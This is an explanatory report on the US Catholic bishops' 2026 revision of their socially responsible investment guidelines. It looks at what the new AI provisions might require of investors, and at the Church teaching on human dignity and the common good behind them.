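# The US Catholic Bishops' 2026 Investment Guidelines and Artificial Intelligence

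## What the bishops approved and whom it binds

The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), the national assembly of the country's Catholic bishops, follows its Socially Responsible Investment Guidelines when choosing which companies to own shares in and how to use its rights as a shareholder. On 17 November 2026 Archbishop Shelton Fabre of Louisville, Kentucky, presented a revised text at the bishops' autumn assembly in Baltimore. The bishops approved it the next day by 217 votes to 0, with one abstention. *US bishops revamp their investment guidelines to address AI, private prisons, crypto* (Christian, 2026) lists the main additions as artificial intelligence, private prisons, cryptocurrency and prediction markets (exchanges where people bet on future events). The new text replaces one from November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

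The same assembly also heard an update from the bishops' task force on AI. The task force urged regulation and protections for workers, according to Newsday's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026). *Catholic bishops vote to divest from private prisons* (Hertzler-McCain, 2026) reports that Bishop Oscar Cantú, who gave the update, spoke of significant anxiety about AI among Catholics and his fellow bishops. Governments would have to enact any regulation, but the investment guidelines cover the USCCB's own money, which the bishops control.

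### The conference and the tools of an investor

The USCCB has its own staff, committees and budget. Its membership includes roughly 270 active bishops, according to *U.S. Catholic Bishops Add a Day of Prayer for Racial Justice* (2026) by Christopher Hale, a commentator who writes the newsletter *Letters from Leo*. Each diocese keeps its own accounts under its own bishop, who answers to the pope rather than to the conference. The country has no common Catholic treasury that the bishops could redirect by a vote in Baltimore.

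Socially responsible investment (SRI) weighs a company's moral and social effects as well as its financial return. Christian dates the practice to the social justice movements of the 1970s and, drawing on a 2020 history by Blaine Townsend, of the asset manager Bailard, counts Catholic sisters among its early advocates in North America. The practice spread further in the 1980s and 1990s.

Suppose a diocese owns shares through an outside manager and does not want to invest in tobacco. It can give the manager a screen, a rule that keeps companies with a stated activity out of the portfolio. Supermarkets sell cigarettes too, so the screen needs a revenue limit, which is the share of revenue from the objectionable activity at which a company is excluded. A limit of 10 percent excludes a cigarette maker but not a supermarket that earns 2 percent of its revenue from tobacco. If the diocese already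 owns shares in the cigarette maker, the manager sells them, which is called divestment. An investor that owns nothing the screen excludes can adopt it without divesting.

The diocese still owns shares in the supermarket, and using its rights as a shareholder to change how the company behaves is called active ownership. The diocese might begin by writing to the managers and meeting with them. It can also vote on directors and other business at the company's annual meeting. Few shareholders travel to such meetings, so most vote without attending (proxy voting), often through an adviser. According to The Catholic University of America, two advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, manage 97 percent of the proxy vote market. Both have agreed to offer clients a voting policy that the university designed to match the bishops' guidelines. The policy became available for the spring 2026 season, so it matched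 the 2021 guidelines.

If letters and votes on other shareholders' proposals achieve nothing, the diocese can file a shareholder resolution, a proposal that all shareholders vote on. The resolution might ask the supermarket to report on how its stores keep cigarettes from minors. The vote usually does not bind the company, so managers can ignore even a majority, though they then have to explain themselves to the shareholders.

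An investor who sells a company's shares can no longer vote them, while one who keeps the shares in order to vote still takes a share of the profits. Every version of the guidelines has to separate the companies whose shares should be sold from those whose shares can be kept and voted. Most of the hard questions about AI companies concern which group they belong in.

### Who has to follow the guidelines

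Christian reports that the USCCB relies on the guidelines in its own investment strategy and shares them with dioceses, eparchies (the dioceses of the Eastern Catholic churches), religious communities and other Catholic organizations for voluntary use. The same was true of the 2021 version. Christian Brothers Investment Services (CBIS), a Catholic investment manager, described that version as a directive for the USCCB's investments and an inspiration for religious communities, dioceses, universities, healthcare organizations and foundations, which could draw on it at their discretion.

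The guidelines do not bind dioceses, although the bishops approved them almost unanimously. Under canon 455 of the Code of Canon Law, a bishops' conference can issue binding decrees only where universal church law provides for it or the Holy See gives a special mandate. Such a decree also needs the votes of two thirds of the members and a review in Rome. In all other matters each diocesan bishop keeps his own authority. The 217 votes in 2026 amount to about four fifths of the active bishops, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement, but the USCCB offers the guidelines as a resource and not as a decree. The conference has even less authority over religious orders, because they own their property and answer to their own superiors.

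The same assembly also passed a resolution on diocesan financial reporting. Catholic Culture's *US bishops approve guidelines on socially responsible investing, diocesan financial reporting* says the resolution, first adopted in 2000 and renewed every five years, requires most diocesan bishops to send information about their finance councils to the archbishop who heads their province. The archbishop in turn reports to the senior bishop under him. The investment guidelines include no such reporting requirement for dioceses, so a bishop who disregards them does not have to explain this to anyone.

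A bishop may still feel some moral pressure to follow the guidelines. InfoVaticana's *Los obispos de EE. UU. actualizan sus directrices de inversión* (2026), an article from the day of the vote, calls them a moral reference for the dioceses and reports that the bishops undertake to apply them as stewards of the resources in their care. A bishop who voted for the text in November would have to explain, at least to his own finance council, why his diocese holds shares that the guidelines rule out for the USCCB. This pressure rests on consistency and reputation, and its strength will vary by diocese.

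The guidelines do not bind individual Catholics. Someone whose retirement account holds a fund that the USCCB would refuse breaks no Church rule. But the guidelines draw on the doctrine of cooperation with evil, which concerns when it is wrong to contribute to another's wrongdoing, and that doctrine applies to everyone. A Catholic might therefore have good reason to sell a share that the guidelines exclude. Any obligation to sell would come from the doctrine and the facts about the company, and the guidelines serve as advice on how the doctrine applies to those facts.

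The text of the 2026 guidelines, as Christian quotes it, contains a disclaimer that the USCCB does not endorse the products or services of any financial adviser or investment firm. When a fund advertises that it follows the guidelines, the claim is the fund's own and rests on its own reading of them.

### From 2003 to 2026

The 2021 text was the first update since 2003. The USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Approve Updated Socially Responsible Investment Guidelines* reports that it passed on 17 November 2021 by 216 votes to 10, with 5 abstentions. It took two years to prepare according to CBIS, an investment firm that serves Catholic institutions, and three according to Bishop David Malloy of Rockford, Illinois, who spoke for the text in Baltimore. CBIS emphasizes the role of the USCCB's staff, who it says drafted the text under a working group of bishops chaired by the conference's treasurer. Malloy,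 as Our Sunday Visitor reported, described a consultation among nine USCCB committees, with CBIS managing the process. The firm thus helped organize the writing of rules that its clients might adopt, which gave the bishops practical expertise and the firm a commercial interest in the outcome.

The working group began by surveying the bishops and also met with outside specialists and firms that research companies' social and environmental records. The bishops offered few changes when the text reached the floor, according to National Catholic Reporter's *Bishops approve new socially responsible investment guidelines*. The revision brought in the teaching of Popes Benedict XVI and Francis, expanded the policies on the common good and the environment, and added media, telecommunications and impact investing, which means investing in ventures chosen for a social benefit as well as a financial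 return.

The 2021 text called for a review every three years, so the first was due in late 2024, but the bishops did not vote on a revision until 2026. The delay let the drafters draw on *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), which he signed in May 2026 and which deals with human dignity and AI. A revision on the original schedule would have come out before Leo became pope.

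Fabre told the bishops that the new text incorporates several other church documents issued since 2021, which InfoVaticana lists. *Mensuram Bonam*, a 2022 Vatican document, offers faith-based criteria for Catholic investors and is the only listed document mainly about investing. *Dignitas Infinita* is a 2024 declaration on human dignity from the Vatican's doctrinal office. The list also includes the directives that govern Catholic hospitals and a doctrinal note on the technological manipulation of the human body, both of which are relevant to owning shares in medical and biotechnology companies.

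Responsibility for the guidelines, which concern both the USCCB's finances and its social teaching, also seems to have moved from the finance side of the conference to the social teaching side. In 2021 the treasurer led the working group. In 2026 Fabre, who chairs the Committee on Domestic Justice and Human Development, presented the text, and Hale credits that committee with writing it.

Votes in favor rose only from 216 in 2021 to 217 in 2026, but votes against fell from ten to none. Fewer bishops voted in 2026 (218, counting the abstention, against 231 in 2021), so some of the earlier opponents may have retired or stayed away. Still, the bishops did not approve every motion with so little opposition. On the same day, according to Hale, they created an annual day of prayer for racial justice by 180 votes to 15, with 7 abstentions.

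### Principles, strategies and categories

The 2021 text rests on two principles of stewardship, which in Catholic usage means looking after goods held in trust. Financial stewardship requires the USCCB to seek a reasonable return on its money, and ethical stewardship requires it to consider what the companies it invests in do to earn that return. Because the return must be reasonable rather than the highest possible, the USCCB can exclude some investments even if doing so costs it money. The 2021 principle sets no figure for how much it may give up.

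The USCCB uses three strategies to put the principles into practice. To avoid harm, it refuses to buy certain shares or sells the ones it has. To work for change, it keeps shares in companies with a mixed record and uses its rights as an owner. To promote the common good, meaning the social conditions that let groups and individuals reach their fulfillment, it looks for investments that do good, including impact investments.

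In the 2021 release the USCCB summarized the choice between the strategies in a maxim: "we invest if we can affect positive change", and otherwise sell or stay out. The maxim is hard to apply because it requires the USCCB to predict whether it can change a company. A conference with a small stake in a very large company can seldom show that it caused any change, though it can nearly always hope for some. Read literally, the maxim would also allow the USCCB to own a company in any business so long as reform seemed possible. The 2021 policies are stricter, ranging from a flat refusal to invest, for the gravest matters, to dialogue with management for others.

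Those policies fall under five headings in the 2021 text:

- protecting human life, which includes abortion and euthanasia
- promoting human dignity
- enhancing the common good
- pursuing economic justice, which includes the treatment of workers
- saving our global common home, a phrase of Pope Francis's for the natural environment

InfoVaticana reports that the 2026 revision keeps the strategies of avoiding harm and working for change, and brings them into line with recent church teaching. Fabre emphasized the second, calling shareholder action an important strategy and saying that divestment is sometimes appropriate, but so is working for change from within. InfoVaticana's article lists only two strategies, while the 2021 text has three, and does not mention promoting the common good as a separate strategy.

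The new guidelines keep at least the aim of the 2021 version. In a passage that Christian quotes, the bishops commit themselves to companies that "promote human dignity and enhance the common good", which nearly repeats two of the 2021 headings. Another passage refers to "obtaining good value that is also of a wider common good", which joins a financial aim to a moral one, much as the two principles of stewardship did. Neither passage proves that the principles and the five headings carried over unchanged, and the names given above are those of 2021.

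### How the revision was received

Press coverage varied with each writer's concerns. Fraga (2026), in *US bishops' updated guidelines for investing consider AI, environment, social justice*, stressed AI's effect on society, along with the economy, education and healthcare. InfoVaticana, a conservative Spanish-language site, devoted a section of its article to the guidelines' encouragement of shareholder pressure over abortion, euthanasia and assisted suicide. Hale, whose sympathies differ, welcomed the exclusion of companies that build or run private prisons and detention centers, and presented it and the vote on racial justice as parts of one long campaign. The guidelines passed without opposition, perhaps partly because they gave such different readers something to approve of.

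The bishops voted on the document as a whole, so the 217 votes for the guidelines do not show how many bishops supported any single provision, such as the policy on AI or the one on prisons. Several accounts presented the result as a vote to divest from private prisons, and Hale wrote that the conference had "pulled its money out" of the companies that run them. That goes further than the rule he describes, under which the USCCB will no longer invest in such companies. The rule is a screen, and it leads to divestment only if the USCCB had shares in those companies to sell.

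## What the guidelines say about artificial intelligence

Unlike the 2021 text, the 2026 guidelines have a section on artificial intelligence. According to InfoVaticana, Fabre told the bishops that the main change in the revision was the addition of "new questions", and AI is one of them. Catholic Culture also reports new provisions on AI. Neither account lists or quotes the provisions, so it is unclear from these reports how strongly they bind investors. Investors who want to apply the section would need the exact wording in the final text, which the USCCB has posted on its website with Fabre's remarks and an infographic on the new provisions.

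### What the section covers

Fraga gives the most specific description, writing that the guidelines address AI's impact on society and "look at the economy, education and healthcare, among other issues". These could be areas where the bishops consider AI's effects, or separate topics elsewhere in the document. The 2021 text already had a heading on economic justice, and the revision draws on the directives for Catholic hospitals, so the bishops had reasons to discuss these topics apart from AI.

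Still, the bishops had linked all three to AI before. In June 2025 they wrote to the leaders of Congress about AI's effects on healthcare, education and the economy, as well as family life, warfare and other subjects, according to the USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*. The conference might well have organized its investment policy along similar lines a year later. The overlap is only modest evidence of this, because almost any document on AI and society would mention jobs, schools and hospitals.

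The number of companies the section covers depends on which meaning is right. A policy on AI's impact on society in general applies most naturally to companies that build AI systems. A policy on AI in education and healthcare would also cover companies that few investors would think of as AI companies, such as a publisher that sells tutoring software to schools or an insurer that uses a model to decide which treatments to pay for.

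### Exclusion, engagement or encouragement

A provision on AI could forbid the USCCB to invest in certain companies, ask it to press the companies it invests in to change, or encourage it to fund useful ventures. CBIS's *AI and the Catholic Investor's Responsibility* calls these options exclude, engage and enhance. The terms come from *Mensuram Bonam*, so they were available to the drafters of the 2026 guidelines. CBIS wants to use its influence as an investor to redirect AI rather than avoid it, and writes that "to disarm AI is not to abandon innovation". CBIS is only one investment firm, and the bishops were free to choose a stricter or looser approach.

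The new rule on private prisons and detention centers is an outright exclusion. Hale quotes it as covering companies that "build or administer" them. Few companies do either, and a fund manager can identify them without much dispute. A similar rule for AI would exclude most of the stock market, because most large companies now run some kind of AI system. A workable exclusion would have to name a particular use of AI, such as generating sexual images of children or choosing military targets without a human decision. Older policies, including those on weapons, might already cover some of those uses.

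The press coverage offers a few clues about which option the bishops chose. *Catholic bishops vote to divest from private prisons, pass guidelines on AI* (Hertzler-McCain, 2026) uses "divest" for prisons but "guidelines" for AI in its headline. The headline of *U.S. bishops update investment guidelines to address AI, cryptocurrency, private prisons* (Christian, 2026) ends with the quotation "Encourage them to be moral in what they do". That describes engagement, though the headline does not link the quotation specifically to AI. Fabre emphasized working for change as a shareholder, but he was talking about the guidelines as a whole.

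In *Catholic funds hold millions in military AI firms*, an opinion article about Catholic-branded funds with shares in the software company Palantir, Pan (2026) describes the bishops as tightening their investment rules. That doesn't necessarily mean the AI section excludes any companies, since the new exclusion of prison companies would be enough to justify the description.

Headlines are weak evidence for what a rule requires. A better reason to expect the section to rely mainly on engagement, perhaps with exclusions for a few specific uses, is that an AI exclusion is hard to define. A broad exclusion would also require the USCCB to give up investing in several of the largest companies in the American stock market, and 217 bishops seem unlikely to have agreed to that with no votes against. This is an inference, and one sentence in the guidelines could disprove it.

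If the section does ask for engagement, its effect depends largely on how specific the request is. Suppose the bishops ask investors to press companies to respect human dignity in their use of AI. One manager might write a single letter a year to Alphabet, Google's parent company, while another files a resolution asking for the results of child-safety tests. Both could say they follow the guidelines. A provision that specified the tests would let a diocese check whether its manager had complied. Encouraging certain investments is weaker still, because nobody can point to a particular investment that the USCCB was obliged to make and did not.

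### The 2021 policies on media and technology

The 2021 text dealt with technology in two places. Policy III.5 covered media and social media companies, under the heading on enhancing the common good. Policy V.7 covered technology companies, under the heading on the environment.

Each policy is written for a kind of company, which limits how well it fits AI. A social media company that uses AI to choose which posts people see falls under III.5 even if no one mentions AI. A chatbot developer is a technology company, so V.7 is the closer match. But because V.7 is listed under the environment, it gives a shareholder an obvious basis for asking how much electricity the chatbot uses and a much weaker one for asking whether it is safe for a lonely teenager. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan is neither a media company nor, in the ordinary sense, a technology company, so neither policy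 clearly fits it.

Investors could still act on these matters before 2026 without a policy on AI. The 2021 headings on human dignity and economic justice are broad enough for an investor to ask a company about a teenager's safety or a refused loan. CBIS (2026) reports that in 2017, before the 2021 text, it began engaging companies on protecting children online. It filed shareholder resolutions at the telephone companies Verizon and AT&T, and later joined resolutions at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and at Alphabet.

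The 2026 section therefore gives investors more clarity than new permission. They can now raise AI as a subject of its own, without first arguing that it is a media or environmental issue. The heading also gives managers who have never thought about AI a reason to start. Whether the section adds new obligations depends on its wording.

InfoVaticana and Catholic Culture do not report what happened to III.5 and V.7. If the bishops kept both, a company such as Meta could fall under three policies, which might require different actions. In practice the strictest would prevail, because an investor who has sold Meta under one policy cannot engage it as a shareholder under another.

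### What counts as an AI company

The phrase "AI company" covers businesses that make very different decisions, and a provision that suits one may make no sense for another. For an investor it is useful to separate three groups, although the bishops may draw the lines elsewhere:

- **Model developers** train AI models. They choose the training data, decide which requests a model should refuse, and test it before release. Alphabet and Meta are examples.
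- **Chip and cloud suppliers** provide the computing power. Nvidia designs the chips that many developers use, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers in data centers. They decide whom to sell to and on what terms.
- **Firms that only use AI** buy it from others for their own work. Hospitals, banks, retailers and schools are in this group. They decide which tasks to give to a model and whether a person checks the results.

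Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarize patients' records, and a summary leaves out an allergy. The developer could have trained the model to make fewer such mistakes, or warned hospitals how often it makes them. The hospital could have required a nurse to compare each summary with the record. The company that made the chips could have done almost nothing except refuse to sell them. A shareholder who wants to prevent similar mistakes would therefore accomplish more by engaging with the developer or the hospital than with the chipmaker.

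Large technology companies often belong to more than one group. Alphabet trains the Gemini models, designs its own AI chips, rents out computing power through Google Cloud, and uses AI in its search engine and advertising business. Nvidia is mainly a supplier but also releases models. An investor in such a company has to identify which activity a provision concerns before judging whether the company complies.

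The bishops' wider statements on AI concern all three groups. In 2026 the USCCB published ten headings for keeping AI at the service of humanity, in a document separate from the investment guidelines. Most of the headings can easily be turned into questions for a company, although they were not written for investors. The table below lists seven of them, each with an example of a business decision it could apply to and the companies that make that decision. The examples do not come from the USCCB.

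| USCCB heading | Example of a decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Protect children and the vulnerable | Whether a chatbot may hold romantic conversations with minors | Developers, and firms that build products on their models |
| Promote the dignity of work | Whether to retrain or dismiss staff whose tasks a model can do | Mostly firms that use AI |
| Ensure human beings are responsible for decision-making | Whether a person reviews each refused insurance claim | Firms that use AI |
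| Be responsible stewards of creation | How to power a data center | Cloud suppliers, and developers with their own data centers |
| Defend truth in the digital age | Whether to label generated images and video | Developers and social media companies |
| Protect privacy, personal data, and personal freedom | Whether to train a model on customers' messages | Developers, and firms that hand over the data |
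| Ensure transparency and accountability | Whether to publish the results of safety tests | Developers |

Firms that only use AI appear often in the table, while chipmakers hardly appear, although they are among the companies that have gained most from AI. If the investment guidelines reflect the same concerns, an investor who applies them only to well-known AI developers will miss many of the decisions the bishops care about.

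### Four test cases

An investor who sold Alphabet's shares because of a fault in Gemini, for example, would also be selling a stake in Google Search, YouTube and Gmail. Excluding the company would be simple but crude, because most of its business would have nothing to do with the fault. Engagement suits Alphabet better because its shares are publicly traded, CBIS has already joined a resolution there, and a shareholder can direct a request at one product. Under the 2021 text, III.5 was the natural policy for YouTube and V.7 for the company as a whole, but neither was written with a general-purpose model in mind.

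How the guidelines would treat Nvidia depends on how the bishops measure a company's involvement. Nvidia's chips run models that help doctors read scans and models that produce fraudulent messages, and Nvidia does not control which. If the measure is control over how AI is used, Nvidia is further from any particular harm than Alphabet, which decides how its own models behave. But a screen based on the share of revenue from AI would exclude Nvidia first, because Nvidia earns the great majority of its revenue from data center chips, much of it from AI, while Alphabet still earns most of its revenue from advertising. A provision for engaging with companies would avoid this result, but shareholders would need to request something a chipmaker can act on, and might ask Nvidia how it checks who its customers are.

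HCA Healthcare, a publicly traded company that runs hospitals in the United States, announced in 2023 that it was working with Google Cloud on AI tools to help doctors and nurses with medical notes and other records. HCA earns its money from treating patients and does not sell AI, so a revenue screen would not catch it. The two 2021 technology policies did not cover it either. If the bishops do address AI in healthcare, as Fraga's description suggests, the 2026 section gives a shareholder a reason to ask HCA whether staff check what the tools write and whether patients know about them. An investor would probably have to check any hospital company against the policies on abortion and euthanasia first, and might rule it out before considering AI.

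Rules written for shareholders are hardest to apply to a developer with no publicly traded shares, such as OpenAI when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. A screen against OpenAI would have changed nothing in most portfolios, and no outside shareholder could have brought a resolution to a public annual meeting. A Catholic institution could still have had money in the company indirectly. Microsoft, whose shares many funds own, had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019. Some universities and foundations also put money into venture capital funds, which buy stakes in private companies and seldom let their investors choose which ones.

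A provision meant to cover a private AI developer such as OpenAI would have to specify whether it covers indirect holdings. If it covered only companies whose shares the USCCB owns directly, it would not apply to a private developer. If it also covered stakes owned by those companies, excluding OpenAI would raise the question of whether to sell Microsoft, which has many other businesses. Engagement is a middle course, since a Microsoft shareholder can ask the company what conditions it attaches to its investments in AI developers.

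Some private developers eventually sell shares to the public, and a fund that tracks a stock market index may then buy those shares automatically. An institution that waits until then to set its policy could already own some through such a fund.

The bishops can talk to AI developers without owning shares in them. Catholic World Report's *U.S. bishops hear update on Church's efforts to address AI* (2026) describes how they set up their AI task force in September 2026, after meeting AI experts and representatives of technology companies. Cantú, who chairs it, told the assembly that the Church should take part in conversations with technology leaders, with "neither naïve enthusiasm nor unfounded fear". The guidelines may also be relevant to those conversations. CBIS's *USCCB Updates its Socially Responsible Investments Guidelines* explains that the 2021 text was meant to direct the USCCB's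 other work on corporate responsibility as well as its investments. If the 2026 text has the same purpose, the conference's staff could use its AI section to decide what to ask of a private developer. The developer could decline, and the bishops would have no shareholder vote to oppose that decision.

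## Why the bishops treat AI as a moral question

The 2026 guidelines exclude some AI companies on the basis of human dignity. According to an Associated Press report published by the Catholic news site Crux, the USCCB will not invest in a company that designs, develops or manufactures AI if the technology fails "to safeguard the dignity of the human person". The conference will also encourage companies to protect children from exploitation online and to support workers who lose their jobs to automation. The AI section is stricter than most of the press coverage suggested, but fund managers need to know what the bishops mean by dignity before they can apply the exclusion.

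The bishops draw on Catholic social teaching, the body of teaching on economic and political life that popes have built up since Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum* in 1891. They judge technologies by two of its concepts, human dignity and the common good.

### Human dignity as a test

In Catholic teaching, a person's dignity is the worth that comes from being created in the image of God. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that two Vatican departments wrote and Pope Francis approved, gives the fullest account of how dignity bears on AI. It contrasts dignity with a view it calls functionalist, which values people for the work they can do. An unconscious patient, who can do no work, has the same dignity as an engineer. The contrast matters for AI because software now does some of the work for which employers value people, and if human worth depended on output, people would lose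 worth as machines improved.

*Dignitas Infinita*, a document from the Vatican's doctrinal office, distinguishes the dignity that nobody can lose from social dignity, meaning the quality of the conditions in which a person lives. A technology can fail to safeguard dignity by worsening those conditions, or by leading people to act as though others lacked the dignity they can't lose.

The Vatican asks anyone who evaluates an AI system to consider its purpose, the means it uses and the view of the human person built into its design. For example, a bank might use a model to decide who gets a loan. Lending to people who will repay is a legitimate purpose, but the means may be wrong if the bank obtained its data without the customers' knowledge. The design may also reflect a false view of the customer if it treats past behavior as determining future behavior and gives customers nobody to appeal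 to. The Vatican objects to this last fault in particular because it denies people the chance to change.

Pope Francis, whom the Vatican quotes, called a technology ethically sound to the extent that it helps people respect human dignity and express it more fully. This standard is a matter of degree, but an investment screen must either exclude a company or allow it. Two managers could agree on every fact about the bank's model and still disagree about whether to sell their holdings in the bank's supplier. Whoever applies the USCCB's exclusion therefore has to decide how far a company's AI can fall short before it fails the standard.

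### The common good as a test

In the 1960s, the Second Vatican Council defined the common good as a set of social conditions. Honest courts and reliable news are two such conditions. Nobody can own a private share of either, and everyone is worse off when they deteriorate.

This makes the common good different from total welfare. An economist who only added up gains and losses could approve of a system that made the rich much richer and the poor slightly poorer. The Vatican, again quoting Francis, says that technology that worsens inequality and conflict is not true progress. The dignity test rules out the opposite case, in which a majority gains by mistreating a few.

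Some harms show up only under the second test. A fake video of a politician wrongs the politician, which the dignity test covers. But when fake videos are common, viewers also doubt genuine recordings, even though nobody has defamed them. The Vatican treats this loss of trust as damage to the foundations of society.

The principle of the common good also applies to who owns AI. The Vatican is concerned that a few powerful companies control the main applications of AI and could use them to steer public opinion for their own benefit. It adds that those companies might keep most of the value AI creates, leaving little for the businesses that use it. In finance, it favors a variety of institutions and warns that relying entirely on digital technology would reduce that variety. These concerns are hard to turn into an investment screen, because a company might make a safe and useful product and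 still have too much power, and a rule against investing in bad technologies would not exclude it.

### From the tests to responsibility

The tests tell an investor what to look for in a technology. A further argument connects what they find to the people who run AI companies. Popes and Vatican departments have developed it across several documents, and its steps are:

1. Technology is not neutral, because its design and ownership shape how people live.
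2. AI now affects work, truth, privacy, war and the way people make decisions.
3. Only human beings can be morally responsible, so those who direct AI answer for its effects.

The first step is needed to stop a company from leaving all the responsibility with its customers, and the second to show that the company's responsibility concerns something important.

### Whether technology is neutral

The first premise comes from *Laudato si'*, Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. Francis wrote that technological products are not neutral, because they create a framework that shapes how people live along lines that suit powerful groups. He added that choices that look purely technical are really choices about what kind of society to build. In 2025 the Vatican applied the point to AI, writing that products reflect the worldview of the people who develop, own, use and regulate them. Leo XIV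 returned to it in *Magnifica Humanitas*, in a passage on "the technocratic paradigm and digital power". Francis uses "technocratic paradigm" to mean a habit of mind that puts efficiency and control first and expects technology alone to solve the world's problems.

Church Life Journal's *What Comes After the Failure of Technocracy?* borrows the example of television to explain Francis's view. Television changed political campaigns, schools and churches as well as evenings at home. A family that refused to buy a set still lived in a country whose candidates campaigned for the cameras. A technology can therefore affect people who never chose to use it.

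Many engineers would argue that tools are neutral and users are responsible. A general-purpose model can translate a letter for an immigrant or write a message that cheats her out of her savings, but its developer neither sends that message nor knows that anyone will. Catholic Moral Theology's *From the Archives* says Catholic thinking once leaned the same way, and reads *Laudato si'* as a break with this "instrumentalism", the view that technology is merely an instrument. As evidence, the essay points out that only two of the eleven notes in Francis's main passage on technology refer to earlier Vatican writing on the subject. This suggests a break, though Francis might also have cited little because little existed.

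The Vatican kept part of the older view. In its 2025 note, it grants that AI, like anything people make, can serve good or bad ends, and that a moral judgment has to consider how people use it. It calls misuse by malicious individuals a more immediate concern than the theoretical risks of AI. But it holds that responsibility begins with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee a system, and that users share it.

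Chatbots for children show why the reply is persuasive. The Vatican worries that children who grow used to chatbots may come to treat human relationships as transactions, and it holds that nobody should misrepresent AI as a person. Suppose a company gives its chatbot a name and a life story, and programs it to say that it missed the child. The child chose none of these features, and a company that designed them to create an attachment cannot plausibly hold a ten-year-old responsible for becoming attached.

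The example refutes the claim that users alone are responsible, but it does not show how to divide responsibility when several parties contribute. The objection is stronger for a chipmaker, whose product is compatible with almost any chatbot, than for the company that wrote the life story.

### What AI affects, and whether its benefits outweigh the harm

The Vatican's 2025 note is also the main source for the second premise. On work, it accepts that AI can create jobs and free people for more interesting tasks, but it says that current practice often makes workers keep pace with machines, subjects them to automated surveillance and erodes their skills. On truth, it distinguishes false statements a model produces by accident from fakes people make to deceive. On privacy, it says AI can infer how someone behaves and thinks from a small amount of data. It connects this to religious freedom,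 since a government could use the same methods to watch believers.

The passages on war and decision-making are firmer. The Vatican repeats Francis's call for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, which find and strike targets without direct human intervention. It argues that such weapons cannot make moral judgments and that they make war easier to wage, which weakens the principle that war must be a last resort. The Vatican also holds that a human being must decide how a patient is treated, and it rejects using AI to allocate treatment based mainly on cost or efficiency.

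Leo takes the situation just as seriously. In a passage of *Magnifica Humanitas* quoted by Catholic World Report, he writes that "new forms of dehumanization" threaten human dignity in the era of AI.

The evidence for the premise is uneven. Deepfakes have already hurt people, but the effect on jobs is less certain, and the Vatican itself describes gains as well as losses. Its claim that digital technologies have increased inequality relies on a remark by Francis about the evidence to date. Parts of the note are also out of date. In January 2025, *Antiqua et Nova* described AI mostly as "narrow" systems built for specific tasks, and general-purpose models have since taken over many of those tasks. This strengthens the premise, because a single company's design decisions now affect more areas of life.

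A critic can accept all these effects and still argue that AI's benefits to the poor and the sick outweigh them. If a model finds tumors that doctors miss, more people die with every month of delay, and patients with the fewest alternatives are harmed the most. The Vatican accepts much of the factual case, listing better diagnosis, new treatments and wider access to care for isolated people among the possible benefits, along with advances in farming and education and early warning of extreme weather.

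One of its replies is the principle that nobody may violate human dignity for the sake of efficiency, which rules out some harms whatever their benefits. This will not persuade a critic who thinks that saving enough lives can justify almost anything.

A second reply concerns who benefits. The Vatican fears a "medicine for the rich", in which wealthy patients get advanced preventive tools while others struggle to obtain basic care, but this prediction could prove wrong. The Vatican also warns against replacing doctors and nurses with machines, because this would deepen the loneliness of the sick. That warning has much less weight for a villager who lives a day's travel from the nearest clinic, since she may have no doctor and must choose between an AI model and no care at all.

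The most persuasive reply is that society can usually have the benefit without the harm. A hospital can use a model to find tumors and still have a doctor explain the result and decide on treatment with the patient. Charles Camosy, a bioethicist at the Catholic University of America who advises the bishops' AI task force, takes this position. The Associated Press quotes him as wanting to keep human beings at the center of healthcare "even as we use so-called artificial intelligence to improve outcomes". The Church has its own reasons to want better outcomes, since Catholic hospitals treat more than one in seven American patients each day. The documents offer principles but no worked answer for cases where the benefit can't be had without the harm, as might be true for the villager.

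### Who answers for the effects

The Vatican bases the third premise on the claim that only a person can be a moral agent, because only a person freely chooses and accepts the consequences. A machine makes what Francis called a technical choice among possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistics. The Vatican holds that even a future system that appeared truly intelligent would still only perform functions. A philosopher who thinks a machine could one day be a moral agent will disagree, but could still accept the conclusion for the systems companies sell today, since nobody would excuse their developers by blaming the software.

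People often cannot trace how a neural network reached its answer, and no one person can oversee all the data behind it. If a model refuses someone's insurance claim for reasons that no employee understands, each employee can honestly deny having made the decision. The Vatican responds by requiring accountability at every stage and placing final responsibility on the people who decide with the model's help. On this view, a company that adopts a system it cannot explain is responsible for that choice. The Vatican also admits that people cannot always predict a technology's effects at the start, which suggests that a company also has a duty to watch for harm after release and correct it.

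The Vatican addresses its standard of dignity to the "developers, owners, operators, and regulators of AI", as well as to its users. How much responsibility an owner with a few shares in a large company bears is a question for the doctrine of cooperation with evil.

Bishops are not engineers, which gives critics a reason to doubt their judgment even if the argument is sound. In a 2025 letter quoted in National Catholic Reporter's *Bishops to US Congress*, the bishops acknowledged that they "are not technical experts". Cantú said more bluntly in a recent video that bishops don't know much about technology, "but we're learning quickly".

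The bishops defend their involvement by saying they speak as pastors, with a responsibility for human life and dignity. Cantú told the Baltimore assembly that the Church has two thousand years of wisdom about the human person, truth and the common good, which Silicon Valley cannot engineer. The Vatican also relies on subsidiarity, the principle that each task belongs at the level suited to it. Families, companies and governments each have a part in directing AI, so bishops do not have to do the engineers' work. Knowing how to build a targeting system, in turn, does not qualify an engineer to decide whether a machine should choose whom to kill. The Associated Press reports that companies debating how to make their models morally good increasingly ask religious leaders for advice.

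The defense works well for principles but less well for verdicts on particular products. To decide whether a chatbot fails to safeguard dignity, someone has to know how often it gives dangerous advice, what the company tested and whether the tests were any good. The 2026 exclusion requires judgments of this kind, so the USCCB will need technical help to apply it.

### What the USCCB did before the vote

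The USCCB had applied this teaching to public policy for more than a year before it revised the guidelines. The chairmen of several of its committees wrote to Congress on 9 June 2025, a month after Leo's election. Catholic Review reported that they wanted the common good, human dignity and respect for the truth to guide AI policy. They repeated Francis's phrase "growing crisis of truth" and mentioned deepfakes and the misuse of political news.

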